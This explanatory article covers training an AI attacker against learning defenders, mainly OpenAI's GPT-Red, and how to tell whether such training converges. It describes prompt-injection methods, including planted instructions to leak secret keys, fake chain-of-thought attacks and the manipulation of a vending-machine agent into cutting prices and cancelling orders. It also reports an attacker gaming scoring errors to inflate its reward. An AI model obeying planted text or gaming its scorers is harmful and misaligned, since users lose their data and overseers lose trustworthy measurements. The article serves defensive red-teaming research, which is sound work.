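# Training One Attacker Against Several Learning Defenders, and Whether the Process Converges

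## One attacker, several learning defenders, and what convergence can mean

In adversarial training, developers attack a machine-learning model while it is still learning and train it on the attacks that work, which makes it harder to fool. For language models, developers have usually taken these attacks from fixed collections that people wrote by hand or produced with known techniques. In a newer approach, another language model, the *attacker*, learns to make other models fail. A *defender* learns to resist the attacker while still doing its ordinary task. Training both sides, at once or in turns, is called *co-training*. Many papers call it *self-play*, a broader term for a model learning from games against other models or copies of itself.

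Nobody has settled whether an attacker trained against several learning defenders keeps improving or levels off, partly because "converge" can mean at least four different things here.

Suppose a company has three assistants, one that answers email, one that summarises contracts and one that writes code, and all three read documents that outsiders can edit. The attacker controls one such document and writes an instruction into it to achieve a goal, such as making the assistant upload private files to an outside server. This attack is called a *prompt injection*, and it works if the assistant follows the planted text rather than its user. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an attacker that the company trained for internal use, describes much the same threat, in which the instruction may sit in an email, a web page, a code repository or the output of a tool. After each batch of attempts,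 training adjusts the attacker and all three assistants. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that work or, in some papers, the share of test cases in which at least one attempt works.

### Reward, policy update and advantage

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the many numbers that training adjusts. The weights determine how probable each continuation of a given text is, and researchers call this mapping from text to probabilities the model's *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the *reward*. A policy update then shifts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable.

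The attacker's reward can be as simple as 1 if the assistant carries out the planted instruction and 0 otherwise. The defender's reward has to be more complicated, because an assistant that refuses all work is safe but useless. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them.

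The update does not use the raw reward. It uses the *advantage*, which is how much better an attempt scored than a baseline. Bullwinkel and colleagues let the attacker try the same goal several times and compare the attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the attacker writes eight versions of a planted instruction and two of them work. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the two successful texts more probable and the other six less so. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the batch. An attacker trained this way therefore learns only from opponents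 that it beats sometimes but not always.

Training against three assistants also requires a *reward rule*, which combines their results into one reward. If a planted text fools two of the three, the mean of the results is 2/3, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1. An attacker trained on the minimum gets no reward until it finds a text that fools all three, while one trained on the maximum can permanently ignore the two assistants that are hardest to fool.

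### Frozen defenders and learning defenders

The simplest arrangement trains an attacker against one *frozen* defender, a model whose weights stay fixed while the attacker learns, which makes this an ordinary optimisation problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it to produce a working attacker, and also as a warm-up before co-training, since an untrained attacker would let the defender dominate. However, the attacker may learn little beyond the peculiarities of that one model. Researchers check for this by measuring *transfer*, how well attacks found on one defender work on another.

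An attacker can also face several frozen defenders. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that an attacker trained only on an easily fooled model failed against a stronger one, while an attacker trained on both together beat both. This is consistent with how advantages are calculated, since the attacker has some successes against the easy model to learn from even when it has none against the strong one.

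When an attacker trains against one learning defender, the defender changes during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues update the two sides in turn, freezing each while the other learns. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, update both concurrently and keep two separate models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing one model, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore an unsafe defender.

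The company with three assistants has the remaining arrangement, in which one attacker trains against several learning defenders. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's attacker this way, and *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with groups of agents on both sides.

People hope this training will do two things. The first is to supply training cases that never get too easy. As the assistants learn to ignore crude planted instructions, the attacker has to find subtler ones, which the assistants then train on. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single defender by freezing one side at a time. Its attacker is a search procedure that prompts a fixed language model for new attacks and records what worked, so it learns through that record and not by changing any weights. Against a static set of attacks, the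 defender cut the attack success rate from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and then had almost nothing left to learn. In the final test, attacks succeeded 36.4% of the time with no defence, 9.7% against the defender trained on the static set, and 4.2% against the defender trained on the adapting attacker. The adapting attacker produced a real gain, though training on the static set alone achieved most of the reduction.

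The other hope is that, with several defenders, the attacker will earn little from exploiting an oddity of the email assistant that the contract and coding assistants do not share. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, make this argument for scoring every attacker against every defender, and note that overfitting to a single rival is a well-known failure in older work on competing populations. Wallace and colleagues had a related reason, since their early runs with one defender often ended in *mode collapse*, where the attacker narrowed to a few kinds of attack.

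Neither hope implies that training converges. Raj and Deb, who favour the method, call it an open question whether alternating training still converges when many populations update on different schedules. Theirs is a position paper, with no experiment that could answer the question.

### A game with two moves each

Game theory defines settling precisely. Suppose a planted instruction can be disguised as an official notice or a colleague's request, and the defender is a small model that can learn to check closely for only one of them. The attacker gets +1 if the attack works and −1 if it fails, and the defender gets the opposite. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first.

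| | Defender checks notices | Defender checks requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker forges a notice | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Attacker forges a request | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so this is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each the loser would do better to switch. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose between their two options with equal probability. The attacker then succeeds half the time, and neither side can change that rate on its own.

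At equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defenders may still be unsafe, because a contest can reach equilibrium with an attack success rate of 50%.

Liu and colleagues prove a much more comforting result. If their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, as judged by their reward model. The proof needs a defender that can always refuse, for a reward of exactly zero, while unsafe answers score below zero. Suppose the defender's equilibrium answer to some prompt were unsafe. The attacker could use that prompt every time, leaving the defender with a negative payoff. The defender could then gain by refusing everything, which contradicts equilibrium. The defender in the table has no such option, and neither, really, do the three assistants, since an assistant that ignores every document fails its user. Liu and colleagues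 also grant that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and their theorem does not cover a defender that has only come close.

Realistic versions of the game are also mostly not zero-sum. If the coding assistant resists an attack and also finishes its user's program, it gets a higher reward, but the attacker loses nothing extra. Paulus and colleagues argue that forcing the rewards to cancel does harm, because an attacker rewarded for whatever the defender loses can win by making it produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. With one attacker and three assistants, a Nash equilibrium requires that none of the four models could gain by changing its strategy alone. Pan and colleagues train toward a stable equilibrium between attackers and defenders, but their training rule does not guarantee one.

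### Four meanings of "it converges"

Most literally, convergence means that the weights stop changing. Theorists ask whether the *last iterate*, the strategy a player holds at the end of training, settles on an equilibrium. But weights can also stop changing without reaching one. If every attack in every batch fails, all the attacker's advantages are zero and it stops learning, even though there may be a winning attack it never tries. Developers also often shrink the updates towards the end of a run, which slows the weights whether or not the players are near an equilibrium.

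A weaker claim is that *average play*, the average of all the strategies used during training, approaches an equilibrium. In the game above, suppose the attacker begins by forging notices while the defender checks requests. The attacks work, so the defender switches to checking notices. The attacker moves to requests, the defender follows, and the attacker goes back to notices. Over a full round, each side spends half its time on each move, which matches the equilibrium mixture, but neither side ever plays that mixture. This matters in practice because a company normally deploys one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model from one moment in training, and every defender checkpoint in this cycle always loses to one of the two forgeries. Such cycles are a standard problem in game theory, which has many results on when they die out.

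In experimental papers, convergence usually means only that a curve has flattened. When Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they trained "until convergence", they mean that the attacker's and defender's rewards levelled off. A stable attack success rate is still useful, and Raj and Deb propose subtracting it from the attacker's success rate against an undefended model to measure how much the defence hinders the attacker. But the rate depends on both models together, and you can't tell from it what either one is doing.

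The remaining meaning of convergence is that the attacker's success against a fixed set of opponents stops rising. To check this, researchers save a set of defenders, stop training them, and test each later version of the attacker against them. Paulus and colleagues come closest to this meaning when they write that their attacker "converges into a strong, general-purpose red-teaming agent", although an attacker can be strong against many models and still be improving.

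### How a flat rate can hide progress

In this invented example, we save the attacker and a defender at three points in training and play every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint. Each entry is the share of the attacker's attempts that succeed.

| | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Middle attacker | 64% | 40% | 20% |
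| Late attacker | 83% | 64% | 40% |

During training, each attacker meets only the defender from the same stage, so the training curve follows the diagonal and shows 40% at all three stages. The curve is flat because both sides improved a lot at the same pace, although it would look like convergence to anyone watching it. The late attacker beats the early defender more than twice as often as the early attacker did, and the late defender has cut the early attacker's success to a fifth of what it was.

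The same flat curve could come from two models that had stopped learning, and then every entry in the table would be 40%. It could also come from a cycle in which the late attacker has returned to its early methods and does no better against the early defender than it did at the start. Telling these cases apart requires the off-diagonal entries.

Falling curves are just as easy to misread, because an attacker that can learn may still lose ground to a defender that is also learning. When Yang and colleagues froze the defender, their search procedure raised attack success from 27.3% to 66.2%. When they let both sides learn, attack success under the same procedure fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. The falling curve doesn't show whether the attacks in the last round were better or worse than those in the first.

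*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports real training runs in which the attacker's success rate alone does not show even whether the defender was learning. Late in training, between 57% and 65% of attacks worked in the run with a learning defender, and between 51% and 67% in the run with a frozen one. The attacks kept working even though the learning defender was doing very well by its own training measure. In the last 20 training pairs of each late update, it always favoured the better response over the worse one more strongly than the original model did. The comparison rests on a single random seed, so small gaps between the runs mean little.

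## How GPT-Red was trained against a population of defenders

GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train one attacker against many learning defenders. OpenAI announced it in July 2026 as an internal *red-teamer*, meaning a person or model that attacks a system on its developers' behalf to find weaknesses before outsiders do. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of reinforcement learning for automated attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model in the GPT-5 series.

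There is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but only weak evidence that training against many learning defenders made it strong, because no published experiment varies that factor alone.

### One round of training

Suppose the defender is the coding assistant from the earlier example, and its user has asked it to fix a failing test. A round of training has seven steps.

1. The training program draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the population. OpenAI made most of its environments by converting tasks that it already used for ordinary training, so they include web browsing, email, calendars and long coding jobs.
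2. The program picks an insertion point, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal. Here the goal might be to make the assistant send a secret key to an outside server. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point.
3. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender. A tool places the draft at the insertion point, runs the defender and returns a record of what it did, along with feedback from other models that act as judges. The attacker can revise and retry within a limited number of queries before it submits one final attack.
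4. Programs and language models check whether the final attack is valid. If it isn't, the attacker's reward is 0.
5. The program places the final attack at the insertion point and resumes the defender from there. OpenAI discards all the trial runs from step 3.
6. The program scores both sides, checking whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished its user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender, using what each did and the reward it earned.

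The trial runs in step 3 make an attacker stronger even before any training. Wallace and colleagues prompted a frozen model to attack and found that, for the same number of queries, it broke more test cases when it could revise after each reply than when it made independent attempts. The difference was largest when it had many queries. Training adds to this strength. GPT-Red succeeds more often than GPT-5.5 with the same tool and number of queries, and it tends to use the tool more.

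Each round involves only one defender, so GPT-Red can study the email assistant and write one attack, then study the coding assistant and write a different one. It does not need a single text that fools the whole population. Over many rounds, its average reward is the mean of its results against the defenders, weighted by how often the program draws each one.

### Unequal rewards and invalid attacks

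In the coding example, the attacker gets a reward if the defender sends the key, even if the defender also fixes the test. The defender is supposed to ignore the planted instruction and fix the test. If it ignores the instruction but gets too confused to fix the test, it has failed its user, but the attacker still gets no reward. This avoids the gibberish problem that Paulus and colleagues identified in zero-sum rewards.

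Wallace and colleagues score other environments differently. In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker uses the user's own message to try to override instructions from the developer or the system, which should take priority. A program can often check who won, and the rewards are often symmetrical. In a third group of environments, the attacker tries to get harmful information out of the defender. A judge scores how close the answer is to a maximally harmful one, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it. GPT-Red's training therefore mixes contests that are close to zero-sum with others that aren't, so a convergence theorem for zero-sum games would not apply to all of it.

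The validity check exists because an attacker can often earn reward more easily by cheating. A real outsider might control part of a web page, but not the search tool that fetched it or the file where the user keeps standing instructions for the assistant. Wallace and colleagues therefore let GPT-Red change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. In some environments they also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. For attempts to extract harmful information, they reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and merely ask the defender to translate or reword it. Without these checks, the defenders would train on attacks that no outsider could carry out or that would gain an outsider nothing.

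An invalid attempt gets a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary failed attack. This can still discourage cheating, because the invalid attempt has a negative advantage when other attempts at the same goal succeed.

Attackers also learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring, which a check on the attack itself may not catch. In one of the direct environments, the system's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Such tricks, which Wallace and colleagues describe as common, raise the attack success rate without exposing any weakness that a user would care about. Part of an attacker's measured improvement can therefore come from getting better at finding scoring errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company reworked the scoring for its later tests of GPT-5.6 to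 remove ambiguity and make it harder to exploit.

### Dips, recoveries and saved opponents

To study the training dynamics, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct prompt injections. The attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained only to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse. The defender started as one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered during training. The researchers attribute the dips to the defender learning to resist the attacker's current strategy, after which the attacker switched to another. This pattern alone does not rule out a cycle like the one in the two-move game.

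Two other observations make a pure cycle unlikely. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early in training, while some stronger and more complex kinds emerged only later. One of the late kinds is the *fake chain of thought*, which imitates the defender's own reasoning so that the defender treats planted text as something it has already worked out. (Human researchers reached a very similar attack at around the same time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, though OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red got there first.)

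The other observation comes from playing saved attackers against saved defenders, as in the invented table above. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender checkpoint. This is the paper's best evidence that an attacker can keep improving while its opponent learns, because each saved defender is fixed, so changes in the defender can't hide or exaggerate the attacker's improvement. However, the evidence comes from one kind of task, and the description of the experiments names only one defender.

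The defenders' resistance to direct injections also rose fairly steadily on tests held out from training. Wallace and colleagues compared these defenders with others trained against two frozen attackers, one with the query tool and one without. The defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and finished with the best scores.

A better frozen opponent might have narrowed the gap, though the paper does not test this. The frozen attackers were prompted models with no training as attackers, so the comparison mixes the benefit of a skilled attacker with the benefit of one that adapts during the run. Training an attacker first and then freezing it would separate the two.

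Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a frozen defender. These attackers did better against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to narrow to a few kinds of attack. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence on whether training against a learning defender produces a better attacker, but Wallace and colleagues describe it in two sentences and give no figures.

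They report no plateau in any of these experiments. That is weak evidence against one, because a curve still rising when a run stops doesn't show where it would have levelled off. They also publish no training curve for the attacker in the run that produced GPT-Red.

### One defender or many

OpenAI moved to a population of defenders because its early runs with one defender suffered from mode collapse. According to Wallace and colleagues, adding many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to look for each opponent's particular weaknesses.

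In an early run, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. The researchers then took the attacks it had found against each defender and replayed them on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to write different attacks for different models.

This complicates the hope, which Raj and Deb share, that training against a population would stop rewarding the attacker for exploiting one defender's oddities. OpenAI's loop rewards this well, because the attacker knows which defender it is facing and can query it before submitting. The population seems to have taught the attacker a more general skill, finding the oddities of whatever model it faces. For a red-teamer that will face new models, this may be more useful than a single attack that works everywhere.

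The nine-defender test has no matching run with one defender, so it can't show how much of the variety came from the number of opponents. Nor can it show what happens when the opponents learn, since all nine were frozen. The published evidence is spread across four arrangements:

| | Frozen defenders | Learning defenders |
|---|---|---|
| One defender | Attackers that did well narrowly and worse on other models, with no figures | Dips and recoveries, and near-steady gains against saved defenders; mode collapse in many early runs |
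| Several defenders | Attacks that did not always transfer among nine models | The final run as OpenAI describes it, with results for the finished attacker but no training curve |

Early runs with one learning defender often collapsed, but the controlled experiments, which are also described as using one defender, went well. Something other than the number of defenders may explain the difference, such as the starting models or the tasks.

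It is also unclear how much the defenders learned in the final run. In their announcement, Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red and a diverse collection of defenders "are trained simultaneously", and the researchers similarly told MIT Technology Review that both sides got better over many rounds. But in the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that they trained GPT-Red in the final run on "a suite of past defender models", up to and including GPT-5.5. Both descriptions would be true if the defenders started as copies of past models and kept learning. The paper doesn't report how many defenders there were, how often each one changed, or whether some stayed frozen.

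The final run also combined the population with far more computing power, a wide range of environments and the query tool. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, so comparing the two models measures what all this training added, but not how much each part contributed.

### How strong the finished attacker is

In OpenAI's best-known test of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues internally rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people planted instructions for AI agents to find. With GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for the human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it was not just repeating memorised attacks.

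Part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans comes from being able to query the defender while writing an attack. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans without the query tool and did much better with it. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people at red-teaming in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate.

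Two smaller tests used complete agents. In one, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. In the other, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that neither had trained on. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued. Because GPT-5.5 was a frozen model searching for attacks, its plateau does not show whether training levels off.

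Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red less training on images, conversations with several turns and extracting harmful information. MIT Technology Review found it weak at attacks that need back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would manage easily. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the magazine that the training loop was a good approach and the results looked "very promising". She still expects human expertise to matter and would like to know where human testing is most needed.

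### GPT-5.6 trained against a frozen attacker

Wallace and colleagues finished training GPT-Red before they used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's loop, and GPT-Red stayed fixed while GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. In one part of this work, the researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

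The resulting figures vary widely with the choice of attacks. The three versions of GPT-5.6, from most to least capable, are Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for all three on indirect injections, which reach the model through outside content.

| Attacks | Success rate against GPT-5.6 | Source |
|---|---|---|
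| GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts | 0.05% (Sol) | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, averaged over all attempts | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) | TechRepublic |
| Saved fake-chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1%, down from 94.8% against GPT-5.1 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23%, down from over 90% against GPT-5 | MIT Technology Review |
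| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and task areas | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test | Wallace and colleagues |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correcting one scoring error | Wallace and colleagues |

The first two rows are low partly because they count every query to the defender, including early drafts that the attacker later improved. The 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded, so comparing it with 3.77% would greatly exaggerate how much safer GPT-5.6 is.

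The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes a related point, that a rate of about 3.8% lets many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, at least one of 20 would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0377)^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

Real attempts aren't independent. The figure could be lower because every attempt may fail in some scenarios, or higher if the attacker learns from its failures. OpenAI also ran its tests without the additional safeguards around its deployed products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

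The gain did not come from the model simply refusing more requests. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected, and they also tested whether it refused legitimate requests. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, however, and TechRepublic notes that independent testing is still needed to learn how well the results carry over to other applications.

The main limitation for judging convergence is that GPT-Red was frozen and could not adapt to GPT-5.6. Its low success rate shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist that fixed attacker. Resuming GPT-Red's training against GPT-5.6 would show whether the success rate climbs again, but OpenAI has published no such test.

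Over a longer period, OpenAI's practice does resemble training in turns. The company trained a series of weaker predecessors to GPT-Red and used their attacks on successive production models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red's success rate falls with each newer model, which measures the defenders' progress against one fixed attacker. OpenAI has not published a corresponding measure of the attackers' progress, which would require running each predecessor against the same fixed set of models.

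### GPT-6 Astra and the next attacker

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections on the GPT-Red tests introduced for GPT-5.6, up from 96.23%. It also resisted 99.99% of direct injections, and OpenAI calls that test saturated.

An outside test left more room for improvement. The security company Gray Swan, working with OpenAI, used 1,810 selected attacks from its own 2026 competitions. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in resisting attacks from outside OpenAI's training loop, though these attacks were also fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to the new model.

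In its account of GPT-6 Astra's robustness, OpenAI mentions its "latest internal red-teaming attackers" but names no successor to GPT-Red. It tested resistance to harmful requests partly with an attacker whose output it had kept out of training. Newer attackers probably exist, but OpenAI gives no details of how it trained them or how they compare with GPT-Red. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw resistance to harmful requests get worse in its November models and partly compensated by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests.

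Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to provide a better learning signal for the next attacker. The way advantages are calculated gives some reason to doubt this, because the attacker needs some successes to learn from. Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts at a time, each with an independent chance of success. At a 3.77% success rate, about 26% of these groups contain at least one success, compared with fewer than 2% at a 0.21% success rate. The true numbers should be higher, because the attacker rehearses before it submits and a finished attack works more often than an average draft. Keeping older, weaker defenders in the population would also supply some successes, but these would teach the attacker little about the newest model unless the attacks transfer to it.

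## How to tell whether the attacker is still improving

In the 1990s, researchers working on *competitive co-evolution* faced the problem that flat success rates can hide progress. In this method, two populations of programs evolve against each other. A computer scores each program on its contests with the other population, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) treat competitive co-evolution and self-play as two names for the same method.

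The problem is known as the *Red Queen effect*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen used the comparison in 1973 to explain why species in a group go extinct at a constant rate, however long they have been adapting. Their competitors, predators and prey have been adapting too. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) concludes that graphs of success against current opponents are "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress.

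### Playing against saved opponents

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller published a way around this in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. They saved the best pursuer and the best evader from every generation. After the run, they played each one against the saved opponent from its own generation and all of that opponent's ancestors. A pursuer that has improved should catch old evaders more easily than recent ones. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), used a fuller version, playing each saved individual against the best opponents of every generation, including later ones.

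For language models, checkpoints take the place of generations, as in OpenAI's comparison of saved attackers and defenders. With three checkpoints on each side, Cliff and Miller's test of the attacker pairs each attacker with defenders from the same checkpoint or earlier, which makes six pairings. The fuller version uses all nine.

The table below gives invented results for five training runs. Each cell lists the percentage of attempts that succeed against the early, middle and late defender, in that order.

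| Run | Early attacker | Middle attacker | Late attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 40, 20, 8 | 64, 40, 20 | 83, 64, 40 |
| Plateau | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Cycling | 40, 5, 40 | 5, 40, 5 | 40, 5, 40 |
| Forgetting | 40, 20, 8 | 64, 40, 20 | 15, 30, 40 |
| Loss of contact | 40, 5, 0 | 44, 5, 0 | 42, 4, 0 |

In the first four runs, the attacker's success rate against the defender from the same stage stays at 40%, so the training curve is flat. The first run is the earlier example of steady progress, in which the attacker improves against every saved defender.

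On the plateau, both the attacker and the defenders have stopped improving. If the attacker had stopped while the defenders kept improving, the three cells might contain 40, 20 and 8, and the training curve would fall.

In the cycling run, the late attacker and defender have gone back to the methods their early versions used. Three checkpoints can easily be too few to show this. If the developers had saved them exactly one full cycle apart, every entry would be 40% and the run would look like a plateau.

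When the attacker is forgetting, the late attacker is the best of the three against the late defender, but its success rate against the early defender has dropped from 64% to 15%. Defenders can forget too, which is a more serious problem for a company because outsiders can still use old attacks.

In the last run, the late defender beats every attacker every time, so the attacker has no successes to learn from. Cartlidge and Bullock call this *disengagement*. The small differences between the attackers here may be noise, because a success rate near 40% measured on 100 independent attempts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

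### Robots that kept rediscovering the same strategies

Nolfi and Floreano's experiments show that cycling can cancel out progress. They simulated two small wheeled robots, a predator with a camera and a prey that could move twice as fast. Two populations of 100 evolved for 100 generations, with each robot facing the best opponents from the previous ten generations. Averaged over ten runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones against the full set of saved opponents.

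The populations were cycling through the same strategies. Predators that chased could catch prey that sat still beside a wall, so the prey evolved to keep moving fast. Predators then did better by waiting for the prey to come close. Sitting still was a good defence against a waiting predator, so the prey went back to it, and chasing worked again. In the best run, the prey took up fast movement at generation 21, abandoned it at generation 36, and returned to it at generation 58 and again at generation 98.

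Cycles are rarely regular enough to recognise from the results alone. Cliff and Miller predicted that cycling would appear as regular diagonal bands in a shaded grid of the results. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 such plots in the literature and found no regular bands. Eight plots showed progress, four showed none, and ten were an irregular patchwork that they call "tartan".

To find out what the patchwork means, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors. When each player was a set of three probabilities, the populations cycled regularly and the plot showed the bands. When the players were small programs that reacted to their opponent's moves, the populations still cycled, but useful mutations took varying lengths of time to appear, and the plot became a patchwork. They then removed selection, so that the players changed at random, and got a patchwork again.

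An irregular table of results is therefore not enough to tell cycling from aimless drift. Cartlidge and Bullock could tell them apart only by tracking which moves each population favoured over time. With a language-model attacker, researchers could label the kinds of attack each checkpoint uses and check whether the same kinds keep returning in a similar order.

### Archives of past opponents

Keeping old opponents in training can discourage cycling. In 1997 Rosin and Belew proposed a *hall of fame*, which saves the best individual from every generation as a test for later ones. A player that returns to an old strategy then meets the opponents that had learned to beat it. They tested this and two other techniques on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

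Nolfi and Floreano tried the hall of fame on their robots by drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations. With this change, later robots did increasingly well against the saved opponents. The populations used the same kinds of strategies as before, but refined them instead of switching back and forth between them.

The archive helped less when the prey also had a camera. Both sides then improved over the generations even without an archive, probably because the prey could get better at escaping instead of having to switch strategy. Adding the archive raised the scores against saved opponents further. But when Nolfi and Floreano played robots from the two methods against each other, the ones that had evolved without the archive tended to win, though results varied a lot between runs. They suggest that a growing archive reduces the pressure to beat the current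 opponent.

A rising score against opponents from the same run is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current opponents, from historical progress, against old ones, and global progress, against new ones. A table of checkpoints from one run can show only local and historical progress. Simione and Nolfi say that earlier experiments usually ended in cycles and produced no evidence of long-term global progress, but they report such progress in their own.

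A tougher test is to train a new opponent from scratch against one frozen champion. Nolfi and Floreano did this in four set-ups, and in three of them the new opponents quickly learned to beat the champion, even when it came from a run with clear historical progress. By analogy, a defender that resists every saved attacker may still have a weakness that a new attacker could find by training against that defender alone.

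In the fourth set-up, new prey still learned to escape the champion predators, but new predators mostly failed. In 8 of 10 cases, they caught the champion prey less than 15% of the time. The first generation almost never caught it, so selection had almost no successes to build on. The predators that had evolved alongside the prey did better, catching it at least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 runs. So when a new attacker fails, the defender may be strong, or the attacker may have had too few early successes to learn from.

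### Winning while getting worse

With robots, nobody knows the best possible strategy, so it is hard to say how good a population is. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) avoids this problem by using numbers as the players. This made it possible to compare how well a player did against its opponents with how good it was by an outside measure.

*Co-evolutionary Design II*, a set of lecture slides by Noble, summarises the results. In the simplest game, the higher number wins. When each player was scored against 15 opponents, two populations of 25 both reached the maximum. When each player faced only one opponent, the populations periodically stopped giving each other anything to learn from. This game has no cycles, so the number of opponents alone made the difference. That is some reason to expect an attacker to learn more reliably from several defenders,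 although the 15 opponents came from a single population and weren't separately trained models.

Noble also describes remedying loss of contact by rewarding a player for distinguishing stronger opponents from weaker ones, rather than for beating as many as possible. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge were still proposing new remedies in *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), two decades after Watson and Pollack's paper.

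In the second game, each player has ten numbers, and a contest depends only on the number where the two players differ most. The populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and never became good at all ten.

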